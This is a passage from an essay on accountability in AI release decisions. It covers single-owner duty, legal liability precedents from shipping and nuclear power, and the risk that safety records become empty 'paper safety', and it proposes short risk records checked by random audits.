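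The answer is to assign the decision to one person while everyone keeps the duty to notice and report problems. Under the MOD regulation, for example, other commanders keep their own duty of care even where there is a duty holder. In the release example, the head of evaluations would still have to report a security flaw, and the chief risk officer would have to reply, because people soon stop reporting to an owner who never answers. The experiments on shared checking didn't test whether staff keep looking for problems under such a rule, so that remains an open question.

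If the British bank reforms relax the certification rules for less senior staff but keep senior managers' duties, researchers could get some evidence by comparing how often those staff report problems before and after the change.

### Liability and records

Ownership has little effect if owners face no consequences for ignoring it. Courts can impose some consequences. In *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues describe an American case from 1932 in which a tugboat lost its cargo because it had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats didn't carry one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost so little compared with the cargo. Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary AI standards may already carry some legal force, since a court could use them to decide what a reasonable developer would have done.

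On that reasoning, "our competitors don't do it either" would be a poor defence for a developer that lacked an easy precaution, such as a rule to pause when nobody answers. But a claimant would have to show what caused the harm, and the law is not fully settled. The EU abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025, so claimants there have to rely on other laws.

Nuclear power has a stricter rule. An operator that fails to secure its plant remains liable for harm that outsiders cause, so it can't treat an intruder as somebody else's responsibility. Kierans and colleagues would apply the same principle to AI developers whose models other people misuse. However, American nuclear law caps total liability, which weakens the incentive to prevent the worst accidents.

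A large fine on the company gives the board a reason to pay for safety, but it doesn't make any one manager responsible for reading a report. Personal liability does, and Abarca's fine was small enough to suggest that most of the deterrent comes from the investigation and the damage to a career.

Both kinds of liability depend on records, but they also give people a reason to keep those records vague. Protecting owners who can show they worked carefully helps offset this. Ryan and colleagues note that a safety case can serve as evidence of due diligence after an accident, so a manager who asked the right questions benefits from having written them down. A regulator could also treat a missing record as evidence against the company.

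A duty to document can also produce paperwork without much thought. Haddon-Cave calls this "paper safety", and describes consultants who made reports long to justify their invoices and auditors who checked the process without asking whether the aircraft was safe. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts had continued in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, despite formal compliance. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be renamed "risk cases", kept short, and written with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.

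The record for an AI release might be two pages that list the unresolved risks first, then the objections, the decision, the owner's name and what would change the owner's mind. An auditor could pick a few past releases at random and ask each owner to explain the most serious unresolved risk without preparation. Anyone who signed the Nimrod's safety case without reading the reports would have failed this test.
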